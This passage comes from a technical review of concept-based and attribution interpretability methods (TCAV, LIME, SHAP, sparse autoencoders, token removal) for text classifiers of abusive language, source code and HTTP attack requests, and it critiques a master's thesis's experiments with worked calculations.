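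For the concept test, Nejadgholi and colleagues combined the names of protected groups with just under 400 words for disgust and anger. They reported the ordinary TCAV score and a new measure of magnitude, the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the total number of inputs. For the five invented requests in the earlier TCAV example, with sensitivities of 0.6, −0.8, 0.4, −0.04 and 0.7, the magnitude is 1.7/5 = 0.34. Schnoor and colleagues later addressed the same weakness, that the TCAV score counts only signs, but their smoothed score also takes account of the size of negative responses.

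| Classifier | False_Suff | TCAV score | TCAV score, random | Magnitude | Magnitude, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

By the formula above, the Jigsaw classifier gave the hateful sentences a mean probability about 0.20 higher than the harmless ones. The difference was 0.18 for Civil and almost zero for TweetEval. TweetEval also had by far the largest magnitude, so it was the worst classifier by both approaches. The ordinary score could not show this because it was 1 for both Jigsaw and TweetEval.

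A second experiment removed the protected groups and tested four emotions separately. The concept examples again used "They are ...". For each emotion, the challenge set had 40 abusive and 40 harmless sentences about groups such as teachers and football players. Each cell below gives False_Suff followed by the magnitude.

| Classifier | Disgust | Anger | Sadness | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.02 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.25 / 0.01 |
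| Jigsaw | 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.28 / 0.05 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.22 / 0.05 |
| TweetEval | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.17 | 0.35 / 0.11 | 0.35 / 0.13 |

TweetEval is again worst on both measures, but the measures disagree on finer comparisons. Civil has a higher False_Suff than Jigsaw for every emotion but a lower magnitude. Disgust has the largest magnitude for all three classifiers, yet Civil and Jigsaw did better on its challenge sentences than on those for the other emotions. The wording of the sentences may partly explain this. An abusive example calls a group "abhorrent", while a harmless one describes a group as "infuriated by the injustice", so a classifier could separate them by the emotion word without considering the context.

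Comparing magnitudes between classifiers is also risky, because doubling a classifier's logits would double its magnitude too. It helps that Nejadgholi and colleagues compare each value with values for random concepts from the same classifier. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), a study of bias in automatic grading of spoken English, scales each concept direction by the average length of the activations to make magnitudes comparable across layers and models.

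Civil is the same public model that the sentiment study tested. The 2022 study found a TCAV score of 0.87 for very negative words and concluded that the model had learned negative sentiment as a coherent feature. The 2023 study found scores of 0.19 to 0.48 for the four emotions, which did not differ significantly from random, and concluded that the model had not fully learned negative emotion as a coherent feature. The studies used different word lists and computed the CAV differently, and neither separates the effects of these two differences. An auditor relying on only one study could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about this classifier.

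### Later work on text classifiers

Moderators often need to know why a classifier flagged a particular comment. A TCAV score can't explain a single flag because it describes a whole class. *Concept-Based Interpretability for Toxicity Detection* (2025) starts with a moderator who asks whether words such as "hate" or "stupid" were enough to trigger the flag, and proposes a method based on concept gradients.

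Other researchers build concepts into the classifier. A concept bottleneck model first scores a set of concepts and then predicts the label from those scores. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) uses adjectives as concepts to recognise hate speech and counter speech. In 100 offensive German comments, adjectives associated with hate received much higher scores than those associated with counter speech. This is a basic check that the adjectives fit the comments, but it doesn't show how much each one affects the final label.

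In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) test that effect directly. They add small modules to several layers of a language model, and the final prediction uses only the concept values from these modules. To check whether predictions rely on these concepts, they remove the values that most support a prediction and compare the result with removing the same number at random. Their toxicity classifier performed almost as well as an unrestricted one, while an emotion classifier lost some accuracy. The method learns its concepts without human labels and names them afterwards, so an influential concept may have no clear meaning. Like FINER, it can't explain a classifier that is already in use.

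A benchmark could show whether concept scores match the real effect of a concept on the output. *LIBERTy* (2026) specifies how a text depends on concepts such as gender or experience, changes one concept, and has a language model write the altered version. The resulting change in a classifier's output is the reference for judging an explanation. Existing concept-based methods showed substantial room for improvement across five models. The datasets cover disease detection, CV screening and predictions of workplace violence, so researchers would need to create similar pairs of comments to check the results for sentiment and identity terms.

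## HTTP requests and source code: the problem of inputs that vary in length and form

Marmello adapted the code that Nejadgholi and colleagues wrote for the first of the abusive-language studies. To find relations between tokens, he used the vectors of all tokens rather than the [CLS] vector alone, so the size of an activation depends on the length of the text.

A linear classifier can't directly handle inputs of different lengths. It learns one weight for each number in its input, so a classifier trained on ten tokens of 768 numbers has no weights for an eleventh token. The sensitivity formula has the same limitation, since it multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the CAV. A test that uses all tokens must first convert short fragments and full requests to the same size.

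### Three ways to bring texts to one size

Marmello tried truncating, padding and averaging. A useful test case pairs a concept example consisting only of "../../etc/passwd", about ten tokens, with a 200-token request that contains the same path somewhere in the middle.

Truncation cuts every text to the length of the longest concept example. Each request in Marmello's data begins with an IP address, which takes up about seven tokens, followed by the method and the name of the page. If the longest example had 20 tokens, a traversal in a later parameter or a header would fall outside the test. Marmello warns that this can lower the TCAV score. The loss is smaller if the network reads the whole request before the cut, because the vectors of the first tokens then carry some information about later ones. Marmello doesn't say whether the network read the requests before or after the cut.

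Padding extends every text to the longest input the model accepts, which is 512 tokens for a RoBERTa model. The request keeps all its tokens, but the ten-token concept example gets 502 positions of padding. The linear classifier can then learn about path traversal only from the first ten positions, which Marmello calls a positional bias. Padding can also make the CAV measure length. If the counterexamples are full requests, the linear classifier can separate the two sets by where the padding starts.

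Averaging a text's token vectors always gives 768 numbers. Marmello describes averaging across concept samples, but only an average within each text solves the length problem. Averaging makes position irrelevant but loses some information. In the 200-token request, the traversal contributes 5% of the average, while the concept example contains only the traversal. The CAV may therefore partly represent the difference between a fragment and a complete request.

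Averaging also changes what a step along the CAV means. The network never computes the averaged vector, so the step has to apply to the tokens, and the test in effect moves all of them towards the concept at once. Suppose the sensitivities are 0.5 for "../", −0.2 for "GET" and −0.4 for the browser header. They add up to −0.1, so the request counts as negative even though the one token that expresses the traversal has a positive sensitivity.

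Marmello doesn't state how the truncated and padded vectors entered the linear classifier. They were almost certainly flattened, or joined end to end, because the classifier needs a single vector per text and a positional bias requires separate weights for each position. A flattened, padded input has 512 × 768 = 393,216 numbers, but Marmello had about 50 examples for each HTTP concept.

A rough calculation shows why this could be a problem. Suppose the concept shifts the average activation by a distance of 10, and each number in the activation varies independently with a variance of 1. Suppose also that the CAV is the difference between the means of 50 concept examples and 50 counterexamples. Each number in the CAV has an error variance of 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. The next table shows how these errors add up.

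| Numbers per activation | Examples in each set | Length of the error | Angle between the CAV and the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 50 | 5.5 | 29° |
| 393,216 | 50 | 125 | 85° |
| 393,216 | 300 | 51 | 79° |

Real activations don't vary independently, so the true angles are probably smaller. The number of dimensions can't be the whole problem, because Schmalwasser and colleagues computed CAVs from 60 images in layers with up to a million dimensions. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* also reports an average of about 50 examples per concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images. But a texture such as stripes can fill most of a picture, while a ten-token fragment fills only 2% of a padded input.

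A tutorial for Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods, demonstrates a way to reduce the positional bias. It tests a film-review sentiment classifier that takes exactly seven tokens. Each concept example contains a positive word such as "good" or "fantastic", whose position varies between examples, and full stops fill most of the remaining space. The counterexamples are five sets of random lines from poems. The "positive adjectives" concept scored consistently high for three positive sentences and fairly low for three negative ones.

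Three sentences per class are enough for a demonstration but can't establish that the method works. The tutorial's task is also much easier, since seven tokens give only 300 or 400 numbers in the layers it tests. An analyst who spread 50 short traversals over 512 positions would leave most positions without an example. Nicolson and colleagues add that even when the concept's position varies, individual CAVs may still be biased toward some positions, and this bias cancels out only across repeated runs.

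### The two classifiers and their concepts

Marmello mainly studied the twelve-layer classifier of HTTP attacks, and used a classifier of programming languages as a control because it was known to work well. The control is a small public RoBERTa model with six layers that labels source code as Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python or Ruby. Its accuracy and F1 are above 0.999 on a dataset of 100,529 functions from GitHub.

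An outside party trained the HTTP classifier on 601,518 confidential requests, so Marmello needed other test data. He used Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to generate new requests for most of the attack classes and checked the labels by hand, which resulted in 258 requests. Attempts to generate more produced repetitions or badly formatted text.

Marmello describes the HTTP classifier's accuracy as poor without giving a figure. If this judgement was based on the generated requests, another possible reason besides shortcuts is the mix of classes in the training data. The classifier assigned 96% of the generated requests to just five classes, presumably the five that make up 94% of its training data: Code-execution, Injection, Info-Disclosure, Dir-Traversal and XSS (cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a page that other people open). Only 137 of the 258 test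 requests belong to these classes, so even if all its other predictions were correct, the classifier could have labelled at most 57% correctly. Another 47 test requests are labelled Adware, Spyware or Ransomware, for which Marmello's breakdown of the training data lists no examples.

The classes also overlap. Marmello points out that Injection can include both Code-execution and XSS, so a "wrong" label may be a defensible one.

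For the concept tests, Marmello distinguished general concepts, which can occur in any class, from class-specific ones.

| Classifier | Concept | Kind | Examples used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Comments in all six languages | General | 300, from a pool of 8,169 |
| Code | Function declarations in all six languages | General | 300, from a pool of 4,716 |
| Code | Function declarations in one language, such as Python | Class-specific | 300, from pools of 337 to 982 |
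| HTTP | IP addresses, HTTP methods and host names | General | About 50 each |
| HTTP | Path traversal and injection | Class-specific | About 50 each |

The examples are mostly fragments, such as a single comment or "../". Some of the concepts, such as IP addresses and host names, should have no effect in a good classifier. Failing to find an effect is therefore evidence against TCAV only if the classifier uses the concept, and nobody knows in advance which concepts a classifier suspected of relying on shortcuts uses.

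### Clear keywords for one input, scattered words for a class

LIME and SHAP gave readable explanations for single inputs. Marmello wrote a short Python function and its Java equivalent. LIME ranked "def" highest for Python and "println", "void" and "public" for Java. SHAP also picked out "def", along with the punctuation "():" that follows a function's name in Python.

To test whether the classifier depended on such keywords, Marmello wrote code designed to mislead it. A Python function used "end" as a variable name, although "end" closes a function in Ruby. In LIME's explanation, "end" was the only important word in favour of Ruby. In SHAP's explanation, "():" counted against Ruby, but less strongly than "end" counted for it. The classifier may have learned a little about the structure of Python, but a single misplaced keyword outweighed it.

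In some cases, indenting the code with four spaces instead of a tab also changed the prediction substantially, even though a programmer would consider the two versions the same program and the dataset contains both styles.

When Marmello moved from handmade snippets to functions from the dataset, keywords still ranked highest but stood out much less. The length of the inputs could explain this, because the SHAP values in a long function divide the same total among more cues. A total of 0.8 split equally gives each cue 0.20 in a short snippet with four cues, but only 0.02 in a long function with forty. An analyst would see a strong effect in the snippet and hardly any in the function, even if the classifier depended on Python keywords to the same degree in both.

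To describe whole classes, Marmello averaged the scores over 360 code samples (60 per language) and over the 258 requests. The table shows the word with the highest average for some classes.

| Class | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Go | MockTracer (0.13) | funcMap (0.27) |
| JavaScript | var (0.07) | noinfo (0.21) |
| Ruby | md (0.21) | end (0.14) |
| Dir-Traversal | filename (0.46) | path (0.21) |
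| XSS | alert (0.51) | alert (0.39) |
| Injection | 27whoami (0.84) | expression (0.69) |
| Adware | 20hacker (0.0002) | search (0.00) |

Most of the top words for code are names that a programmer happened to choose, and they occur in very few samples. Only a few are language keywords. SHAP ranked "func" second for Go and "def" third for Python, and LIME had "var" and "function" among its top five for JavaScript. Marmello concludes that both methods explain single predictions well but fail to capture the classifier's general behaviour.

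The averages for HTTP requests make more sense, at least for the five classes that the classifier usually predicts. "alert" is a typical command in XSS attacks, and SHAP ranked "../" second for Dir-Traversal. Marmello suspects that the small and unbalanced test set explains this result. Language models may also write stereotyped attacks, which would make words such as "alert" recur more often than in real traffic. The scores for Adware are near zero because the classifier never predicts that class, so the attribution method has almost no output to divide among the features.

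### What the concept tests found

Marmello trained CAVs for every concept in every layer and repeated each test 30 times. Truncation and padding gave similar average scores, which fluctuated from layer to layer. Averaging gave a smoother curve across the layers but less stable scores from run to run. For the "comments" concept in the code classifier, half of the scores lay within about 0.25 of the median with padding and within about 0.5 with averaging, a range that can cover the whole scale from 0 to 1. The difference was smaller for HTTP requests.

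No concept's score rose or fell steadily with depth. Marmello looked for such a trend because Kim and colleagues had reported one in image networks, but its absence in a text classifier is only weak evidence of failure.

The class-specific code concepts came closest to a positive result. "PHP function declarations", for example, scored close to 1 for the class PHP in every layer and every run with padding, and averaging gave similar results. According to Marmello, the classifier may use the concept, or the CAV may simply separate PHP from the other languages. The second explanation is quite plausible, because a PHP declaration differs from random code mainly in being written in PHP.

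Position may also have helped. Each sample in the code dataset is a function, so it usually begins with its declaration, and the padded and truncated concept examples have their declarations in the same place. Path traversals lack this advantage because an IP address and a method always come before them. Consistent with this, "Path traversal" had no noticeable effect on Dir-Traversal, but Marmello's chart of this result comes from the truncated version, which may have cut off many of the traversals. Position can't explain the whole difference, because averaging ignores position and still gave high scores for code.

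Marmello then used a t-test to compare the scores with those of random CAVs. With truncation and padding, no concept's scores differed significantly from the random ones for any class in either classifier. With averaging, some did, but Marmello was hesitant to trust these results because the scores varied so much.

This result is hard to reconcile with the PHP scores. Suppose the concept always scores 1 and random CAVs average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 30 runs each, t is about 9, and the concept passes the test easily. It could fail only if random CAVs also scored close to 1 for PHP, or if the test worked differently from its description. In the first case, almost any direction raises the PHP logit, so the high score is not evidence that the classifier uses function declarations. Publishing the random scores would have shown which explanation is correct.

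The thesis uses a significance threshold of 0.0001 in its method and results chapters but gives 0.001 in its appendix on the t-test. Marmello attributes both to the text version of TCAV by Nejadgholi and colleagues, whose study used 0.001, but with 1,000 CAVs per concept. The next table shows how far apart the two average scores must be to pass, assuming independent runs and a standard deviation of 0.35 for both sets of scores.

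| Runs per concept | Threshold | Smallest difference that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0001 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

With 30 runs, a concept that raised the score from 0.5 to 0.75 would therefore fail at either threshold. A strict threshold is still reasonable, because five HTTP concepts, 15 classes, twelve layers and three strategies make 2,700 combinations, and about three of them would pass a threshold of 0.001 by chance. More runs would have been the better solution, though they can't make up for unsuitable concept examples.

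Marmello also doesn't report the accuracy of the linear classifiers behind the CAVs, which Nicolson and colleagues say is usually 80–95%. Without that accuracy, a reader can't tell whether a CAV failed to represent path traversal or the HTTP classifier ignores a concept that the CAV represents well. Both would give an unremarkable TCAV score, but the first is a failure of the method, while an auditor would want to know about the second. Marmello mentions both possibilities and favours the first.

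The attributions give some support to the second. "filename" and "resize_image" had the highest LIME averages for Dir-Traversal, and neither represents an attempt to leave a folder. However, SHAP gave "../" a fairly high average, so the classifier makes some use of the traversal.

### Tokens that did not match the concept

In the last check, Marmello examined individual tokens. For each concept that had passed the t-test with averaging, Marmello used each token's gradient to compute a separate sensitivity, then highlighted the tokens by this value on a web page. Marmello expected sensitivities to be positive for tokens that belong to the concept and negative for the others.

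In the last layer, only the [CLS] token had a value, as expected, because the classifier's final step uses no other token. Marmello takes this as a sign that the code worked. The averaged version also makes an odd comparison in this layer, because the CAV describes a difference between average token vectors, while the gradient concerns only the [CLS] vector, which may represent the same information quite differently.

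In lower layers, the highlighted tokens mostly didn't fit the concept. For "comments" in layer 4 of the code classifier, the five tokens with the highest values were a full stop, a closing bracket, the word "finalize", a space and the end-of-text marker, none of which was part of a comment. The word "The", which did come from a comment, had a negative value. In the HTTP classifier, the concept "path traversal" did not highlight an obvious traversal in a request.

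These examples are less damaging than they look because the check does not separate two quantities. Whether a token expresses the concept depends on its activation, while its sensitivity depends on the gradient. Suppose the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), as in the earlier examples, and "../" has the activation (3, 4) and the gradient (−0.1, 0).

`presence: (3, 4) · (0.6, 0.8) = 5.0`

`sensitivity: (−0.1, 0) · (0.6, 0.8) = −0.06`

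The token "../" lies far along the concept's direction, yet its sensitivity is slightly negative. Nothing is wrong with this CAV. The negative sensitivity means only that pushing the token even further in this direction would slightly lower the logit. Similarly, a word such as "The" is weak evidence of the programming language, so there is no reason to expect that making it more like a comment would raise the JavaScript logit.

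A fairer check would be to highlight each token according to the dot product of its activation and the CAV. If "../" still scored no higher than "GET" or the browser header, the CAV would not represent path traversal.

The sensitivities were also close to zero. The highest sensitivity for "comments" was 0.00043, so even a step of length 10 would change the output by only about 0.004 if the response stayed linear. A new draw of counterexamples could therefore easily change the signs of these values and the order of the top five tokens.

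### Does TCAV suit language models?

Marmello concludes that TCAV does not suit natural language processing and was ineffective on both classifiers, whereas sparse autoencoders gave more useful results. The abusive-language studies, which used the same family of language models, were much more favourable to TCAV. Their scores also had weaknesses, but some agreed with independent evidence, such as the classifiers' performance on new data.

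The two lines of work differ in so many ways that neither refutes the other.

| | Marmello | Abusive-language studies |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | All tokens, truncated, padded or averaged | [CLS] vector |
| Concept examples | Mostly fragments | Whole tweets or short sentences |
| Number of examples | About 50 for HTTP, 300 for code | 100 per concept in both 2022 studies |
| Computation of the CAV | Linear classifier | Average of examples in 2022, linear classifier in 2023 |
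| CAVs per concept | 30 | 1,000 and 100 in the 2022 studies |
| Kind of concept | Mostly specific strings or syntax | Abuse, sentiment and emotion |
| Classifier | One nearly perfect, one poor | Mostly reliable on familiar kinds of abuse |
| Independent check of the scores | Sensitivities of single tokens | Performance on new data, added sentences, challenge sets |

Neither poor classifier quality nor the small number of HTTP examples can fully explain Marmello's negative results. The code classifier was nearly perfect and the code concepts had six times as many examples as the HTTP concepts, yet the code classifier also produced hardly any significant CAVs.

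The effect of pooling, the way a test reduces many token vectors to one, remains unknown. Marmello started from code written for [CLS] vectors but reports no [CLS] test on either classifier. That comparison would have been the most informative, because if "path traversal" had also failed with [CLS] vectors, the examples or the classifier would more likely be to blame than the three strategies.

The effect of using fragments is also unclear. Sentences of three or four words, such as "They are wonderful", worked as concept examples in the sentiment study, but these are complete sentences that might occur in a comment. The activation of a bare "../" may mostly reflect how unusual the input is. Even with a perfect pooling method, a traversal might be harder to detect than an abusive tone, because it occupies a few tokens in a request that otherwise looks normal, while an abusive tone can run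 through a whole tweet.

The evidence against TCAV comes from a single master's thesis that has not been peer-reviewed, and no other group has repeated its experiments. The abusive-language studies were peer-reviewed, but one group ran all of them. The thesis shows only that three particular ways of combining all token vectors, with fragments as examples and 30 runs per test, gave no trustworthy results on two classifiers, which is narrower than its stated conclusion. This is still a good reason to avoid padding and truncation, which both bias the CAV before the test begins.

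A small experiment could distinguish between the main explanations. An analyst would insert traversals at random positions in ordinary requests, use the same requests with "report.pdf" in place of the traversal as counterexamples, and train separate CAVs on the [CLS] vector and on the average of all token vectors. Repeating this with bare fragments gives four combinations for each classifier. If the CAVs trained on complete requests recognise new traversals and those trained on fragments don't, the problem lies in the choice of examples. If only the CAVs trained on the [CLS] vector succeed, the problem lies in how the test combines the tokens.

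## Checking a concept by removing tokens, and sparse autoencoders as an alternative

A TCAV score describes how the prediction responds to a small change in the network's internal activations. An analyst can also edit the text and see whether the prediction changes. This check needs no CAV, so it can independently support or contradict a TCAV score.

Suppose a classifier labels 200 requests Dir-Traversal. The analyst deletes the tokens that express the traversal, runs the classifier again and finds that 130 predictions (65%) have changed. Deleting the same number of random tokens from each request changes 50 predictions (25%). The traversal tokens therefore account for 80 changes beyond what random deletion causes, or 40% of the requests.

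The random tokens should come from outside the traversal. If 8 of a request's 40 tokens express the traversal, a random choice of 8 from all 40 would include 1.6 traversal tokens on average, which inflates the baseline. Repeating the random deletion many times also helps, because a single draw may remove an important token.

The average fall in probability is worth reporting alongside the count of changed predictions, because the count misses a request whose Dir-Traversal probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the predicted class. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) used this measure on a system that flags unsafe prompts and cites the passages responsible. Deleting all the cited passages lowered the probability of "unsafe" by 0.439 to 0.808. Any competent classifier should show part of this fall, since a prompt may no longer be harmful without its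 harmful passage.

Other measures count how many tokens the analyst must remove before the label changes, or how often removing only the most important token changes it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that explanations that do best on the first measure can do worst on sufficiency, which measures whether the highlighted tokens alone reproduce the prediction. It is therefore safer to choose the measure before seeing the results.

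### Replacing tokens to separate an idea from its spelling

Deleting "../../etc/passwd" removes both the idea of path traversal and the characters that express it, so if the prediction changes, we can't tell which of the two mattered. We can find out by replacing the string instead of deleting it. The next table shows the expected results for a classifier that responds only to the idea and for one that responds only to a literal "../".

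| Edit to `file=../../etc/passwd` | Still a traversal? | Still contains "../"? | Responds to the idea | Responds to the characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write each dot as "%2e" | Yes | No | Same label | Label changes |
| Use `images/../report.pdf` | No | Yes | Label changes | Same label |
| Use `report.pdf` | No | No | Label changes | Label changes |

The first two edits are the informative ones. All three leave a well-formed request, but deletion often does not. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) notes the common objection that edits to text can produce ungrammatical or nonsensical inputs. When this happens, part of the drop in the score may come from the unfamiliar input, as with SHAP.

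*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two remedies, which are retraining the model to separate the two effects and filling the gap with plausible content. If the model is retrained, an auditor is testing a different classifier. The gap can also reveal the class. For example, if every edited traversal ends in an empty "file=", the classifier might react to the empty parameter.

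A random baseline corrects for unfamiliar inputs only if deleting random tokens does about as much damage as deleting the concept's tokens. Removing eight neighbouring tokens leaves one gap, while removing eight scattered tokens can break the method, the host name and several headers. The scattered deletion may then change so many predictions that it hides a real effect of the traversal. Deleting a random run of eight neighbouring tokens would be a fairer comparison.

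An unchanged prediction is also hard to interpret, because a token interchangeable with the removed one may have preserved the label. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) reports that no universally valid test of faithfulness exists, so the removal check works best alongside other evidence.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Both the removal check and the CAV start from a concept that somebody has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for candidate concepts in the activations themselves. It is a small neural network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features. In the version Marmello used, an encoder computes the strength f(i) of each feature, a decoder rebuilds the activation, and training minimises a loss:

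`f(i) = max(0, w(i) · x + b(i))`

`x̂ = c + Σ f(i) × d(i)`

`loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × Σ f(i) × |d(i)|`

Here x is the activation of one token and x̂ is its reconstruction. The autoencoder learns the weights w(i), the constants b(i) and c, and a direction d(i) for each feature. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strengths of the active features and is weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of d(i) because otherwise halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction would lower the penalty without changing x̂.

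Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly from the first two, with strengths of 3 and 4 and a penalty of 7λ, or from the third alone, with a strength of 5 and a penalty of 5λ. Training therefore favours the single feature. If many traversal tokens have activations along (0.6, 0.8), keeping a feature for that direction lowers the total penalty.

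The penalty also makes the strengths too small. With λ = 1, the loss in this example is lowest at a strength of 4.5, which reconstructs (3, 4) as (2.7, 3.6). A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features for each token.

Sparse autoencoders usually have more features than the activation has dimensions. Researchers designed them this way because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. When there are many features and only a few can be active at once, each feature is more likely to represent one thing.

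This design suits free-form text. The autoencoder processes one token at a time, so the length of the request doesn't matter. The classifier processes the whole request first, so each token's activation still reflects its context. No one has to collect concept examples or decide where in the request the concept should appear.

Sparse autoencoder features come without names, so a person or a language model defines the concepts afterwards, by reading the tokens on which each feature is most active and proposing a description. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, rates a label based only on such selected examples as weak evidence. The evidence is stronger if the description predicts when the feature will be active on new texts, including near misses. For example, a feature named "path traversal" should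 stay inactive on a "../" that never leaves the permitted folder.

### What Marmello's autoencoders found

Marmello trained autoencoders on layers 3 to 6 of the code classifier and layers 6 to 12 of the HTTP classifier, with sizes from 768 to 24,576 features. The thesis reports 55 autoencoders in total, but the six sizes it lists for eleven layers would make 66. To get enough tokens for the HTTP classifier, Marmello added 25,065 anomalous requests from a public dataset, CSIC 2010. The classifier labelled 86% of these requests Info-Disclosure or Other and only 26 requests Dir-Traversal. Its labels are unreliable, but if traversals really were that rare, a feature for them would have done little to reduce the autoencoders' training loss.

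Only a minority of the features had a clear meaning. One in layer 8 was most active on tokens typical of cross-site scripting, and its average strength was far higher for that class than for any other. Another feature was among the three strongest in eight of the ten predicted classes. Marmello takes this overlap as a sign that the classifier had not learned patterns specific to each class.

Grouping similar features by clustering gave no reliable results, so Marmello ranked them with a variant of TF-IDF, a formula from text search that favours rare terms:

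`score = strength on the token × ( ln((N + 1) / (n + 1)) + 1 )`

N is the number of tokens, and n is the number on which the feature is active. With 10,000 tokens, a feature active on 99 of them gets a factor of 5.6, while one active on nearly all gets a factor of 1. For code, the top of the ranking contained many keywords, such as "func", "def" and "public". For HTTP requests, it contained numbers, hexadecimal strings and, from layer 8 upwards, tokens related to SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a request.

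Marmello suggests that the classifier picks up the relevance of SQL tokens between layers 7 and 8. That is possible, but a concept can be present in a layer without having a feature of its own. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), for example, a linear classifier predicted reconstruction errors well (AUC 0.925) although no single autoencoder feature passed the tests for that task. Training a linear classifier to recognise SQL injection in layers 6, 7 and 8 would test Marmello's explanation directly.

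Recognisable keywords are also weaker evidence than they seem. The formula gives higher scores to features that are active on few tokens, and a token's activation contains information about which token it is even before any training on the classification task. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on randomly initialised language models sometimes score about as well on interpretability as those trained on real ones. Repeating the analysis on an untrained copy of the classifier would show how many of the keywords appear without training.

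Marmello therefore checked four features by removing tokens. For each feature, he deleted up to 50 of the tokens that activated it most strongly and counted the predictions that moved into and out of each class. He compared these counts with the counts from deleting random tokens.

| Classifier and layer | Tokens that suggested the feature's meaning | Other tokens with strong activation |
|---|---|---|
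| Code, layer 6 | "protected", "public", "private" | – |
| Code, layer 6 | "throw", "raise" | "end", "def" |
| HTTP, layer 8 | Numbers from "01" to "08" | "boot", "echo", "src" |
| HTTP, layer 8 | Tokens related to SQL injection | – |

For some features, deleting their tokens changed predictions more than deleting random tokens did. This shows that the tokens mattered, but not always that the feature means what it appears to mean. Removing the tokens of the "throw" and "raise" feature strongly affected the class Ruby, whose functions begin with "def" and finish with "end", so the result is weak evidence about error handling. Removing the tokens of the "numbers" feature affected the class Code-execution, probably through commands such as "echo".

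Even the baseline of deleting random tokens severely degraded the classification of Info-Disclosure, so a concept's effect on that class is hard to distinguish from the effect of deleting any tokens. Marmello also doesn't state whether the random tokens occurred as often as the feature's tokens. Frequency matters because removing "end" and "def" from Ruby code affects almost every function, while removing 50 rare words affects very few.

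The autoencoders produced readable groups of tokens, but Marmello's preference for them over TCAV is based on an uneven comparison. TCAV had to pass a strict statistical test, while people judged the autoencoder features by reading them, and the removal check covered only four of those features. Training the autoencoders took several days, and analysing a single feature took several minutes.

### Removing the feature inside the network

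Deleting a token from the text removes everything the token contributes, whichever feature the analyst had in mind. To test only the feature, the analyst can set its strength to zero inside the network and leave the text alone. Replacing the activation with the autoencoder's rebuilt version would also discard whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce, so Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that keeps this remainder:

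`new activation = old activation + (new strength − old strength) × d(i)`

Editing the activation avoids broken syntax, but the result may be unlike any activation the network normally produces. The edit can also change the answer through a pathway that the network did not use before.

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, removed features in this way from seven language models on four classification tasks. They compared predictions from the rebuilt activations with and without each feature, and counted changes only among texts in which the feature was active. Counting over all texts would make a rare but decisive feature look unimportant. For example, if a feature is active in 2% of texts and removing it changes the prediction for half of them, the rate is 50% among those texts but 1% over all texts.

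The paper's own method, ClassifSAE, trains the autoencoder together with a small classifier that must reproduce the model's predictions from a subset of the features. The table compares it with a plain autoencoder and with HI-Concept, which trains its concepts to affect the prediction. Coherence is the similarity between texts that activate the same concept, as measured by a separate language model. All figures are averages over the four tasks.

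| Model and method | Predictions changed | Coherence | Share of texts with the concept active |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, plain autoencoder | 2.0% | 0.31 | 20% |
| BERT, ClassifSAE | 9.9% | 0.45 | 10% |
| BERT, HI-Concept | 29.7% | 0.18 | 39% |
| Llama 8B, plain autoencoder | 16.0% | 0.07 | 42% |
| Llama 8B, ClassifSAE | 17.6% | 0.37 | 10% |
| Llama 8B, HI-Concept | 7.3% | 0.10 | 61% |

RoBERTa descends from BERT, so the BERT results are the closest to Marmello's case. Removing a plain autoencoder's feature changed only 2% of BERT's predictions, which suggests that a readable feature may have little influence on its own. HI-Concept's features had much more influence but were harder to interpret. They were active in so many texts that each probably mixed several ideas.

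ClassifSAE trained in under three minutes on BERT, partly because it uses one vector per text (the [CLS] vector) instead of one per token. The short training time makes it practical for an analyst with ordinary equipment, but using a single vector means its features are not directly linked to particular tokens.

### SAEfarer: searching thousands of features

When an autoencoder has thousands of features, the analyst must decide which to examine first. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool to help with this, and demonstrates it on a BERT classifier that sorts AG News articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, of which 8 can be active on each token.

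For each feature, SAEfarer collects the articles that activate it and counts them by true and predicted class. The user can then rank features by a type of error. If a feature is active in 40 articles and the classifier labels 12 of them Business when they are Sci/Tech, the feature scores 30% for that error. With the same ranking for an HTTP classifier, an analyst could see which features are active in Remote-file-Inclusion requests mislabeled as Dir-Traversal, and might find a shortcut such as "filename".

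Some features were specific, such as one for sports statistics and another for two Nintendo game systems. Others had a clear meaning only when they activated strongly. One feature activated most strongly on mentions of nuclear weapons, but weakly on international conflict in general. Another activated most strongly on the Space Shuttle and weakly on people who "shuttled" between places. The ranking treats strong and weak activations alike, so it may connect an error to a concept that most of the affected articles don't contain.

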